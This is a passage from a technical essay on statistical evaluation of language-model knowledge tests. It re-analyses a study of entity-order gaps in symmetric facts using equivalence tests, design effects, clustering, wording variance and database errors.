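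In the "borders with" cell too, OLMo2-13B rejected nearly all the facts in both orders. Among the facts it accepted in at least one order, the gap is 17 to 29 points. Those facts were selected by their results, so this figure can't replace the 0.9-point average, but it shows that a tiny average can come from a strong effect on a few facts. The same calculation for spouses gives 40 to 57 points, so the spouse effect is larger on this measure too.

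Whether small effects add up depends on the case. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that Abelson's example is the most favourable possible, because a player's true batting average is both the predictor and the long-run outcome. With no other lasting influence, the share of variance explained rises from 0.3% in a single trial to 100% in the long run. If other lasting causes accounted for 10% of the single-trial variance, the share would rise to only about 3%. It can even fall if the predictor fluctuates from one trial to the next.

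Asking more questions in a knowledge test increases the number of extra acceptances a difference produces, but not their share of the total. Over a million questions like those in the "borders with" cell, a difference of 0.9 points would mean 9,000 extra acceptances, and the model would still reject about 969,000 links that the database records as true. Repeating a question would not add to the gain, because greedy decoding gives the same answer each time.

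A tiny gap can matter more to a theory. If a theory holds that models store a symmetric link without regard to order, any real gap caused by the order itself counts against it, however small. But something that changes along with the order could also cause a gap. Primbs and colleagues warn about what psychologists call "crud", the tendency of all variables in a large data set to correlate slightly. Some researchers put these correlations as high as *r* = 0.10 in certain fields. Swapping two names also changes how natural a question sounds, which might move acceptance by a point even if entity frequency has no effect. Since two of the other models showed the opposite gap on the same facts, the 0.9-point gap is weak support for any general theory.

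### Where a margin comes from

A margin is the smallest difference that would matter for the question being asked. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to state the margin before seeing the data and to base it on a practical criterion or a known level of noise, not a round number.

The margin can depend on how the result will be used. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the point at which patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" and not just "equal". In *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, Shim (2025) gives the example of an advertising campaign, where a 5% rise in clicks would cover the costs but a 0.1% rise might not. For a knowledge test, suppose a team wants to check 10,000 recorded links and would have to look up how often each name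 occurs to put the more frequent one first. It could set the margin at the number of extra acceptances that would justify the work. A gap of 0.9 points would yield 90 extra acceptances, and a gap of 19.1 points would yield 1,910.

A theory that predicts the size of a gap also suggests which gaps are too small to support it. The explanation from He and colleagues predicts only the gap's direction, so it gives no minimum size. Primbs and colleagues suggest comparing an effect with others measured in the same setting. Compared this way, the "borders with" gap is a twentieth of the largest gap found for the same model.

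Known measurement error can help set the threshold for a difference that matters, because a difference smaller than the disagreement between two careful judges is hard to act on. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because the people who score translations typically disagree by more than that.

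Sampling error is a poor basis for setting the margin above which a difference matters. In He and colleagues' 32 tests on pairs of frequent entities, the largest gap was 2.3 points, in a cell of 700 facts, while no gap exceeded 0.4 points in the two relations with more than 6,000 facts. A margin based on these gaps would shrink as cells grew, so it would do little more than a significance test already does.

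### Testing whether a gap is small enough to ignore

A result marked NS does not show that two conditions are equivalent. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often assume it does. No statistical test can show that a gap is exactly zero, but an **equivalence test** can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin.

The usual method for showing that a gap is too small to matter is the **two one-sided tests** procedure, or TOST, which Shim traces to Schuirmann (1987). It replaces the ordinary null hypothesis of no gap with two null hypotheses: that the true gap is at least the margin, +*m*, and that it is at most −*m*. Rejecting both leaves only gaps between −*m* and +*m*. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the example of a treatment that changes the amount of a protein by less than 5% in either direction, which a researcher might decide is too small a change to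 matter.

With a large number of facts, the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the margin *m*.
2. Compute the observed gap *g* and its paired standard error SE, which depends on the discordant pairs.
3. Reject "at most −*m*" if (*g* + *m*)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Reject "at least +*m*" if (*g* − *m*)/SE is below −1.645.
5. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

The value 1.645 is the one-sided 5% threshold. The steps are equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, *g* ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must succeed and the true gap cannot be above +*m* and below −*m* at once.

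### Four cells and a margin of 2 points

The 2-point margin is an illustration, since He and colleagues did not choose one. The intervals assume that the facts in a cell are independent. Each interval is the widest that the published accuracies allow, because the discordant counts are missing. Rounding could move the ends of each interval by about 0.1 points. All four cells are in the high-to-low setting.

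| Cell | Facts | Gap | Mark | Widest 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse, 0–1K, OLMo2-32B, question | 1,005 | +25.9 | *** | 21.4 to 30.5 | Larger than the margin |
| Borders with, 0–1K, OLMo2-13B, question | 12,718 | +0.9 | *** | 0.6 to 1.2 | Real, but inside the margin |
| Borders with, 0–1K, OLMo2-32B, question | 12,718 | +0.6 | NS | −0.2 to 1.4 | Inside the margin, direction uncertain |
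| Sibling, 10K–100K, OLMo2-32B, statement | 744 | +2.3 | NS | −1.2 to 5.8 | Undecided |

The two cells marked NS support different conclusions. The 12,718 "borders with" facts rule out a gap of 2 points or more for OLMo2-32B, while the 744 sibling facts cannot rule out a gap of zero or a gap of 4 points. Even with the fewest discordant pairs consistent with its NS mark, the sibling interval would still cross the margin, running from about 0.4 to 4.2 points.

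A gap with a star can also be undecided, because a gap counts as larger than the margin only when its whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin. OLMo2-13B's gap of 3.0 points on sibling facts in the same bin has one star, and its interval could run from 0.5 to 5.7 points. The direction is fairly clear, but the gap may be on either side of the margin.

The verdicts also depend on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, both "borders with" cells would probably become undecided. With a margin of 3 points, all four verdicts would stay the same. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margin.

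Whether a difference exceeds the margin can also depend on whether the margin is in points or is a ratio. OLMo2-13B accepted only 2.2% of the "borders with" facts backward, so a margin of 2 points is almost as large as the accuracy itself. If both accuracies in a cell are below 2%, the gap between them always falls inside that margin. With a ratio margin of 1.1, the difference in the "borders with" cell would count as larger than the margin, because the 90% interval for its ratio runs from about 1.2 to 1.6 at its widest. Authors need to say which kind of margin they use when accuracy is near zero.

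Before collecting 60,112 scored answers, Gringras set a margin of 2 points for differences too small to matter. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered safety by an average of 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but inside the margin. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 8.1. An average inside the margin can still hide large opposite effects in individual models.

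*NOLLI* (2026) tested models on the same puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's tests showed a significant language gap for four models, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points. That was within the paper's 10-point margin for practical equivalence, so it called those models "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The margin matched the tolerance the test's designers had allowed when setting puzzle difficulty. It would be too wide for He and colleagues' question, because eight of OLMo2-32B's 12 gaps between the high- and low-frequency bins with the question template are below 10 points.

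In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. With a 2-point margin, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their equivalence tests, while two small models that scored 57% and 63% passed none. The 1,037 questions were too few to tell whether prompt wording affects the small models.

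### How many facts an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to show that two models differ by less than a margin *m*, where *s* is the discordant share:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *s*/*m*²

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, a compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14% of questions. At that rate, the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would raise that to 7,727.

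Singh describes these figures as giving 80% power when the true gap is zero, but the formula gives only about 60%. Both one-sided tests must succeed, and the value 0.842 gives each a 20% chance of failing. One fails when the observed gap is too high and the other when it is too low, so the two failure rates add up to 40%. For 80% power, the value should be 1.282, which raises the required sample size by almost 40%.

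| Margin | Singh's figure for MMLU | Items for 80% power if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 | about 1,330 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | about 12,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A nonzero true gap also raises the number, because the gap is then closer to one edge of the margin and harder to distinguish from it. With a true gap of 1 point and a margin of 2 points, the MMLU comparison would need about 8,700 items.

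If 10% of facts are discordant, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,100 facts. Only four of He and colleagues' 12 high-to-low cells are that large, three of them for "borders with" and one for twinned towns. A margin of 1 point takes about 8,600 facts, which only the largest cell has. Tests of a small gap in most of the spouse and sibling cells would therefore probably be inconclusive.

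Few authors who claim equivalence do these calculations. Singh examined 16 claims, from method papers, official model pages and software documentation, that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual answers behind the claim, so readers can't check whether they are true.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

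A researcher can also report the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would pass. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can tell that somebody has altered their internal computation. Ferrara changed a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in some trials but not others, then asked the model whether anything had changed.

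The score was the probability that a model's response would indicate a change more strongly on an altered trial than on an unaltered one. Ties counted as half, so guessing gives 50%. The score was about 50.07% over 11,216 paired trials. Ferrara argues that a test against exactly 50% would reveal little with so many trials. The reversed test shows that the models' advantage over guessing is below 0.15 points.

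The smallest margin within which two accuracies can be called equivalent is the size of their gap plus 1.645 standard errors. This is at most about 1.2 points for the "borders with" cell of OLMo2-13B and 1.4 points for the same cell of OLMo2-32B. Authors who report it don't have to defend a margin, but readers still have to choose one to interpret the result. For the sibling cell in the table above, the smallest margin is between 4.2 and 5.8 points, so readers could call the two orders equivalent only if they consider a gap of more than 4 points unimportant.

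## How many independent observations a large count contains

A standard error measures variation due to sampling, but in the tests by He and colleagues it isn't obvious what was sampled. Because the models used greedy decoding, asking OLMo2-13B about the same 12,718 "borders with" facts again should reproduce the gap of 0.9 points. The only random step in the procedure is the choice of up to six names for each entity. Apart from that, only the set of facts in the cell could have been different.

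Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Prediction noise arises when a model answers the same question differently across attempts. Data noise arises because another, equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder. The variances from the two sources add up to the total variance. With greedy decoding and fixed names, the prediction variance is zero, so the standard error consists entirely of data noise. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, interpret their deterministic results the same way.

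Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily make a test more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If each question's score is that probability, the scores have a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding makes every answer either certainly right or certainly wrong, which raises the variance to 1/4. Wang similarly found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, data noise overtook prediction noise as the models chose their words less randomly, but the total stayed about the same.

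### Whether a complete list needs a p-value

He and colleagues seem to have tested every fact in Wikidata5M that fits each cell. If the question is only how OLMo2-13B handles those 12,718 facts, the gap is 0.9 points and there is nothing left to estimate. Wang accepts this reasoning for a fixed set of questions that matters in itself, such as a driving test with published questions. On this view, neither the stars nor the NS marks matter. OLMo2-32B accepted about 76 more of the same facts forward than backward, and that difference is a full count even though it is labeled "not significant".

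Researchers usually reply that they want to know about more than the list. He and colleagues draw conclusions about how training text shapes language models, and the listed borders are just those volunteers happened to record. Miller therefore treats a test's questions as a random draw from a "super-population", an unlimited set of questions the test could have included.

In Wang's example of data noise, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any prediction noise, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. A different set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Pairing the answers by question doesn't help much here. Even if the higher-scoring model got the same 50 right and two more, the exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.5.

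The weak point of the reply is that the facts are not a random sample. He et al. kept only entities with at least one name in plain English characters, and they left out pairs in which neither entity is frequent. This kept 59% of Wikidata5M's twinned-town facts but only 14% to 17% of the facts for each of the other three relations. A standard error reflects only sampling variation, so it can't correct for a list that favours certain kinds of couples or places.

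The two views are the extremes of a standard formula from survey sampling. If a test covers a share *f* of a finite population, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − *f*), the **finite-population correction**. The standard error is therefore zero for a complete list, where *f* = 1, and nearly unchanged for a small sample from a huge population. If the "borders with" cell held half of all the links it represents, its standard error would be 71% of the usual figure. Because the correction depends on the population, authors should state which population their significance stars refer to.

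### Facts that share an entity

Miller's super-population view justifies a standard error, but the usual formula also assumes that each fact is an independent draw. In a high-to-low cell, one frequent subject can appear with many rare objects, as when a large region borders dozens of small municipalities. If a model tends to reject questions in which the region's name comes second, many of those facts will favour the forward order for the same reason, so thirty of them provide less evidence than thirty unrelated facts.

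To measure the loss, score each fact +1 if the model accepted it only forward, −1 if only backward and 0 otherwise, as in the standard error of the gap. Let σ² be the variance of these scores, *m* the number of facts about each frequent entity, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two facts about the same entity. The total score for one entity then has the variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

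With independent facts it would be *m*σ². The factor in square brackets is the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. The design effect multiplies the variance of the average score, and its square root multiplies the standard error. Dividing the number of facts by the design effect gives the **effective sample size**. Each fact counts as a full observation when ρ is 0, and all the facts about an entity count as one observation when ρ is 1.

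Extra facts about the same entity soon add little information. If the results on an entity's *m* facts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they count as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent facts, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a region's 500 recorded neighbours count as fewer than ten independent facts.

The formula assumes groups of equal size, but a few entities usually have far more links than the rest. For unequal groups, *m* should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of facts, which is the size of the group that an average fact belongs to. Suppose a cell has 900 facts about 900 different entities and 100 facts about a single other entity. The plain average is 1.1 facts per entity, but *m* is 10.9. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.0, so the 1,000 facts give about as much information as 500 independent ones.

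### Measured design effects

Miller compared standard errors on three tests, with and without accounting for groups of related questions. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from Miller's ratios.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
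|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives about a third as much independent information. Both tests group their questions by passage, so knowing that a test groups its questions isn't enough to predict the size of the correction for grouping.

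Qiu measured ρ directly on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its school mathematics templates into many problems by changing details such as names and numbers. For the model Qiu tested, ρ among problems from the same template was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

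SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, had a much lower ρ of about 0.037 for tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. ρ also varied between the AI systems that attempted the tasks, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value measured on one model may be wrong for another, even on the same questions.

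These figures describe the accuracy of a single system. For a gap between two conditions, the relevant correlation is between the +1, 0 and −1 scores, and it can be lower. If a model accepts all of a region's borders in both orders, both accuracies rise together but every score is zero. The correlation can also be higher, for example if one unusual name causes errors only when it comes second.

Researchers with the individual results don't need to estimate *m* or ρ. Miller recommends **clustered standard errors**, a method from the social sciences, and gives a version for paired comparisons. For a cell of facts, it works as follows:

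1. Subtract the average gap from each fact's score.
2. Add up the results for each frequent entity.
3. Square these totals and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of facts.

If the average gap is small, ten facts that all favour the forward order add about 10² = 100 to the sum in step 3 when they concern one entity, but only about 10 when they concern ten different entities.

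Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a related technique that resamples whole groups from the results. Its intervals, meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, because a single group gives no information about how much groups differ. Authors who report clustered standard errors should therefore give the number of distinct entities next to the number of facts, as Miller suggests.

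Wang's measurements of data noise leave out this correction, so they may be too low for tests with grouped questions. The McNemar's tests in He et al. also treat every fact as independent.

### How much clustering the "borders with" stars can withstand

The published accuracies imply a *z* of at least 4.4 for OLMo2-13B's 0.9-point gap. Clustering would divide this by the square root of the design effect. At *z* = 4.4, the gap would lose its third significance star at a design effect of 1.8 and its last at about 5, where the true standard error is 2.25 times the reported one. With 50 facts per frequent entity and ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, enough to remove every star.

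He and colleagues don't report how many distinct entities the cell contains, so the table shows several possible numbers. Each entry gives the effective number of facts in the cell of 12,718, followed by the lowest possible *z*.

| Facts per frequent entity | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.037 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,670 (*z* = 4.2) | 9,540 (*z* = 3.8) | 6,690 (*z* = 3.2) |
| 50 | 8,540 (*z* = 3.6) | 4,520 (*z* = 2.6) | 2,160 (*z* = 1.8) |
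| 200 | 4,250 (*z* = 2.5) | 1,520 (*z* = 1.5) | 610 (*z* = 1.0) |

The true *z* before correction could be as high as 10.7, if all the discordant pairs favoured the forward order. The cell would then keep at least one star even with a design effect of almost 30. The published figures don't determine where between these limits the cell lies, so its three stars are less secure than they look.

The significance stars for the spouse relation are much more robust to dependence between observations. OLMo2-13B's 19.1-point gap in the rarest high-to-low bin would lose its last star only at a design effect of about 20. Few people have more than a handful of recorded spouses. Even if every frequent person in the cell had three, and all outcomes for the same person were identical, the design effect would be only 3.

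Large counts and strong clustering tend to go together. The "borders with" cells are large partly because one place can border many others, whereas a person usually has few spouses. The relations with the most facts are therefore likely to have the most overstated sample sizes, and they are also where small gaps are marked as significant.

### Facts that overlap at either end

A fact has two entities, and either can recur in other facts. A small municipality may border two well-known regions, so grouping facts by the frequent entity alone misses some of the dependence between them. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives a standard error for data in which each observation describes a pair of units. This standard error allows for dependence between any two observations that share a unit, an approach known as **dyadic clustering**.

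The calculation again subtracts the average gap from each fact's score. For every two facts that share at least one entity, it multiplies their adjusted scores. It adds up these products and doubles the total, because the variance of a sum counts each pair in both orders. It then adds the square of each fact's adjusted score, takes the square root and divides by the number of facts to get the standard error. If facts that share an entity tend to agree, their products are mostly positive, which increases the standard error.

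In the high-to-low cells, an entity can't be the subject of one fact and the object of another, because every subject has more than 100,000 mentions and every object has fewer. This can happen in the high-to-high cells. For example, (France, borders with, Spain) and (Spain, borders with, Portugal) share Spain, but grouping facts by subject or by object would put them in separate groups.

Facts can also be related without sharing an entity, for example when they concern villages in the same district, so it may be unclear which groups to use. Qiu grouped 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The design-effect formula predicted fairly well how much scores varied when each draw contained only some of the groups. The extra variation disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

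A high ρ therefore shows only that a grouping helps to explain the outcomes. It calls for a larger standard error only if a new sample would contain different groups. That is true of a test of the famous towns that volunteers happened to link, since another sample could contain other towns, but not of a test that already covers every country.

### Whether the two settings contain the same facts

Two observations are most dependent when they are copies of the same fact. He and colleagues treat the high-to-low and low-to-high facts as separate sets, but several pieces of evidence suggest that Wikidata5M records many links in both directions.

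He and colleagues found their four relations by searching Wikidata for those with a "symmetric constraint". Martin and Patel-Schneider (2020) explain in *A Logical Approach to Representing Constraints in Wikidata* that under this constraint, if the database lists one direction of a link, it should normally list the other too. In June 2020, just over 3,800 spouse links in all of Wikidata broke this rule. He and colleagues extracted 40,971 spouse facts from Wikidata5M. The two figures come from different versions of the data, but even if all the one-way links were in Wikidata5M, they would make up about 9% of its spouse facts.

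*CoDEx* (2020), another collection of facts from Wikidata, lists "spouse", "sibling" and "shares border with" among five relations for which at least half of the recorded pairs also appear in reverse. Twinned towns are not on the list, so the only evidence for that relation is He and colleagues' results.

If many links appear in both directions, the two settings contain largely the same facts with the forward and backward questions swapped. Their accuracies should then nearly match when the frequent name comes first, and also when it comes second. The next table compares accuracies, in percent, for four pairs of cells for the question template.

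| Cell and model | Facts, high-to-low | Facts, low-to-high | Frequent name first, high-to-low | Frequent name first, low-to-high | Frequent name second, high-to-low | Frequent name second, low-to-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinned towns, 1K–10K, OLMo2-32B | 1,667 | 1,674 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Sibling, 0–1K, OLMo2-13B | 1,707 | 1,711 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Borders with, 0–1K, OLMo2-13B | 12,718 | 13,005 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
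| Spouse, 0–1K, OLMo2-32B | 1,005 | 1,064 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 45.0 | 42.1 |

The similar counts don't settle the matter. If the database stored each link once, in a random direction, the two counts would typically differ by about the square root of their sum. For the twinned towns in the table, that is 58 facts, and the actual difference is 7. In 10 of the 12 pairs of cells, the difference is smaller than the square root of the pair's sum, but that could easily happen by chance.

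The accuracies are better evidence. Two separate random sets of facts would typically differ in accuracy by about one standard error of the difference. Across the 24 pairs of accuracies for OLMo2-13B with the question template, the typical difference is half that, and none exceeds 1.5 points. Separate sets would match this closely less than 1% of the time, and clustering would make their accuracies differ more.

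The match is looser for OLMo2-32B, at about 0.8 standard errors, and the spouse accuracies in the table differ by up to 4.5 points. Accuracies can differ even with many shared links, because a few links are recorded in only one direction and the random choice of names can change a verdict.

The double recording is still an inference. Anyone can check it by counting the high-to-low facts whose reverse appears among the low-to-high facts. He and colleagues released their data on Zenodo, a public research archive, as record 15092788.

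Researchers who build programs to predict missing links in databases have run into a similar problem. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*

FB15k was a widely used test for programs that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. A 2020 study found that about 70% of its test facts appeared in reverse in the training data, so a program could score well by reversing facts from its training data. *KGATE* (2026), a recent toolkit for training such programs, still checks for relations that nearly reverse one another and removes the affected facts from the training data.

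The duplicates would weaken the evidence in He and colleagues' study because the low-to-high setting would no longer be an independent replication. The preference would appear to switch from forward to backward only because the same facts had changed labels. The duplicates would also reduce the number of distinct comparisons, from 192 to about 96 for pairs of unequal frequency and from 144 to about 72 for twinned towns, spouses and siblings. Of those 144 tests, 142 went in the predicted direction.

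Pooling the two settings to get a larger sample would also be misleading. With the frequent name first in every fact, two copies of a link have the same score, so *m* = 2 and ρ = 1. The design effect is therefore 2, and the effective size of the pooled sample is only half its count.

In the high-to-high setting, the two copies of a link cancel out, so ρ = −1 and the design effect is 1 + (2 − 1)(−1) = 0. If most links appear twice, this setting can't serve as a control for the other two.

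Keeping one copy of each link would fix both problems. Researchers could then write each link in the high-to-high cells with the more frequent name first and test whether the model accepts that order more often. If the standard error accounts for entities that appear in several links, this test would show whether the preference disappears when both names are common.

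## Errors that more facts do not reduce

When facts are clustered by entity, each extra fact adds less information, but facts about new entities still shrink the standard error. Other errors stay the same size however many facts a cell holds, because every fact shares them. For example, if a question template sounds more natural with the famous name first, the resulting bias is as large with 50,000 facts as with 500.

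### The variance that comes from wording

Suppose a tester picks *k* wordings from the many reasonable ways to ask about a relation and uses each of them on the same *n* facts. The average gap then has the variance

*F*²/*n* + *W*²/*k* + *I*²/(*nk*)

*F* is the standard deviation of the gap scores between facts, *W* is the standard deviation of the gap between wordings, and *I* measures how much the effect of wording varies from fact to fact. Testing more facts shrinks the terms with *F* and *I*, but only adding wordings shrinks the term with *W*. If *W* is 1 point and the tester uses two wordings, a standard error of √(1/2), or about 0.7 points, remains however large the number of facts *n* is.

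The next table assumes that 10% of facts are discordant and omits the small term with *I*. The last column shows how often a 95% interval that ignores wording would contain the true gap, which is the average gap over all reasonable wordings.

| Facts in the cell | Standard error from facts alone (points) | Standard error with two wordings (points) | Intervals that contain the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
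| 500 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 12,718 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 22% |

Adding facts narrows the confidence intervals around the result for the two wordings used, so the intervals miss the average over all possible wordings more often. In the cell of 12,718 facts, unlimited extra facts would cut the standard error only from 0.76 to 0.71 points. Using ten wordings instead of two, with the same facts, would cut it to 0.42 points.

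In He and colleagues' table, the results for "borders with" show that prompt wording can affect whether a gap is significant. In the high-to-low bin with 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, OLMo2-32B accepted 41.3% of 6,132 facts forward and 38.5% backward when the prompt was a question, a gap of 2.8 points marked with three stars. When the prompt was a statement, it accepted 39.4% and 38.2%, and the 1.2-point gap was not significant. The low-to-high setting, which probably contains largely the same facts, gave gaps of 2.2 and 0.9 points, so the difference between the two templates is unlikely to be due to the particular names the tester drew.

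Two wordings are too few to estimate *W* for one cell. A 95% interval based only on the spread between 2.8 and 1.2 would run from about −8 to 12 points. Across OLMo2-32B's 12 high-to-low cells, the two templates' gaps typically differ by 2.2 points. This corresponds to a *W* of about 1.6, though part of that is sampling noise, so assuming a *W* of 1 point is not excessive.

Adding more bins doesn't average out the effect of wording either. For siblings, the statement template gave the larger gap in all three bins. For "borders with", the question template gave the larger gap in two bins and the templates tied in the third. With Llama3.1-8B, the template even changed the direction of a gap. In the same "borders with" bin, the model favoured the backward order by 1.1 points with the question (not significant) and the forward order by 1.9 points with the statement (two stars).

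Among the effects of template wording, only a shift in the average score creates an error that more facts do not reduce. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) separates global variance, the variation in average score between templates, from local variance, the variation in a single example's score across templates. If half the facts flipped one way between templates and half the other, local variance would be large, but its effect would average out as facts were added. According to the paper, examples a model always gets wrong have zero local variance, which makes the model look more stable than it is. OLMo2-13B's consistent rejection of the rarest "borders with" facts under both templates therefore does not show that it is insensitive to wording.

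Testers can also give different facts different wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) changes the prompt separately for each question, so this kind of wording noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. A tester could write 50 paraphrases of a template and assign them to facts at random, using the same paraphrase for both orders of a fact. With a *W* of 1 point, the floor would fall to 0.14 points without extra computation.

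### Messing's measurements

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the variance formula with terms for the AI models that act as judges and for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In two applications, one on the safety of answers and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large.

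Most of that correction would not carry over to a knowledge test that checks for a fixed word. In the safety application, the terms involving the choice of judge made up 73% of the variance, while wording on its own made up less than 0.5%. Messing's analysis of MMLU is a closer comparison because it uses an answer key instead of a judge. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance. But that test had only 200 questions. In a cell of thousands of facts, wording would make up a larger share, because the variance between items would contribute much less while the average effect of each wording would not shrink.

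Messing also left out a fifth MMLU wording, which didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter and for which many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%, so the size of *W* depends heavily on which wordings count as reasonable. Messing requires wordings to keep the same task and answer format, so He and colleagues' two templates are separate tests, since one asks for "Yes" or "No" and the other for "True" or "False". It makes sense to report both gaps, as they did, but each is then measured with a single wording.

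Coverage also falls in Messing's simulations with real data, as it does in the table above. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and Messing replaced the voters with one AI judge and one prompt. Intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but at 2,000 matches only 78% of them contained the target value.

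Messing's MMLU results suggest that when a test already uses every fact in a database, adding new wordings can still reduce the error. Once the simulated tester had used every question, the error stopped falling for a strategy with one wording. A strategy that used the remaining budget for new wordings reached about half that error.

### Wrong and outdated facts

Wording shifts results by an amount that varies from template to template. Other errors push every result in the same direction, so averaging over templates doesn't remove them. Pairing removes errors that change both verdicts on a fact in the same way, because they add nothing to *b* − *c*, but an error that depends on the order of the names stays in the gap.

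Mistakes in the knowledge base are the easiest case. Estimates of their frequency vary widely because they count different things:

- *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate that 0.24% of Wikidata statements, more than a million, have several values and lack a required detail. These statements need checking but are not necessarily false.
- Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, checked DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. For 1,000 important entities, an average of 14% of facts per subject category had an entity of the wrong type, such as Baghdad as somebody's occupation. The check can also flag true facts, for example when DBpedia expects an "agent" as a company's founder and lists a "person".
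- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected over 1,000 questions from 16 test sets built on knowledge bases and judged 57% of the answers correct on average. The figure for a single set ranged from 20% to 99%.
- Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked only at questions whose answers change over time. In five well-known test sets, between 24% and 64% of those answers were out of date by July 2025.

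Outdated entries matter most for the spouse relation. The template in He et al. asks "Is X married to Y?", but knowledge bases also record marriages that have ended, so the test marks a correct "No" about a divorced couple as wrong.

Pairing cancels most of the error that false entries cause in the gap between orders, because a false fact is false in both orders. If 10% of the entries in a cell are false and the model rejects them in both orders, a true gap of 3.0 points appears as 2.7, and the chi-square doesn't change. Pairing does not correct the accuracies, so an accuracy of 60% on the true facts would appear as 54%.

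### Testing only true facts

He et al. asked only about facts that the database records as true, so the correct answer was always "Yes" or "True", and a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. In the rarest high-to-low bin for twinned towns, Llama3.1-8B accepted 88.8% of the forward questions, OLMo2-13B accepted 3.2%, and the larger OLMo2-32B accepted 17.6%. Llama is unlikely to have learned five times as many obscure town partnerships as OLMo2-32B, so the models probably differ mostly in their tendency to answer yes. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 39.3% of the same 894 facts when they were phrased as questions and 83.4% when they were phrased as statements.

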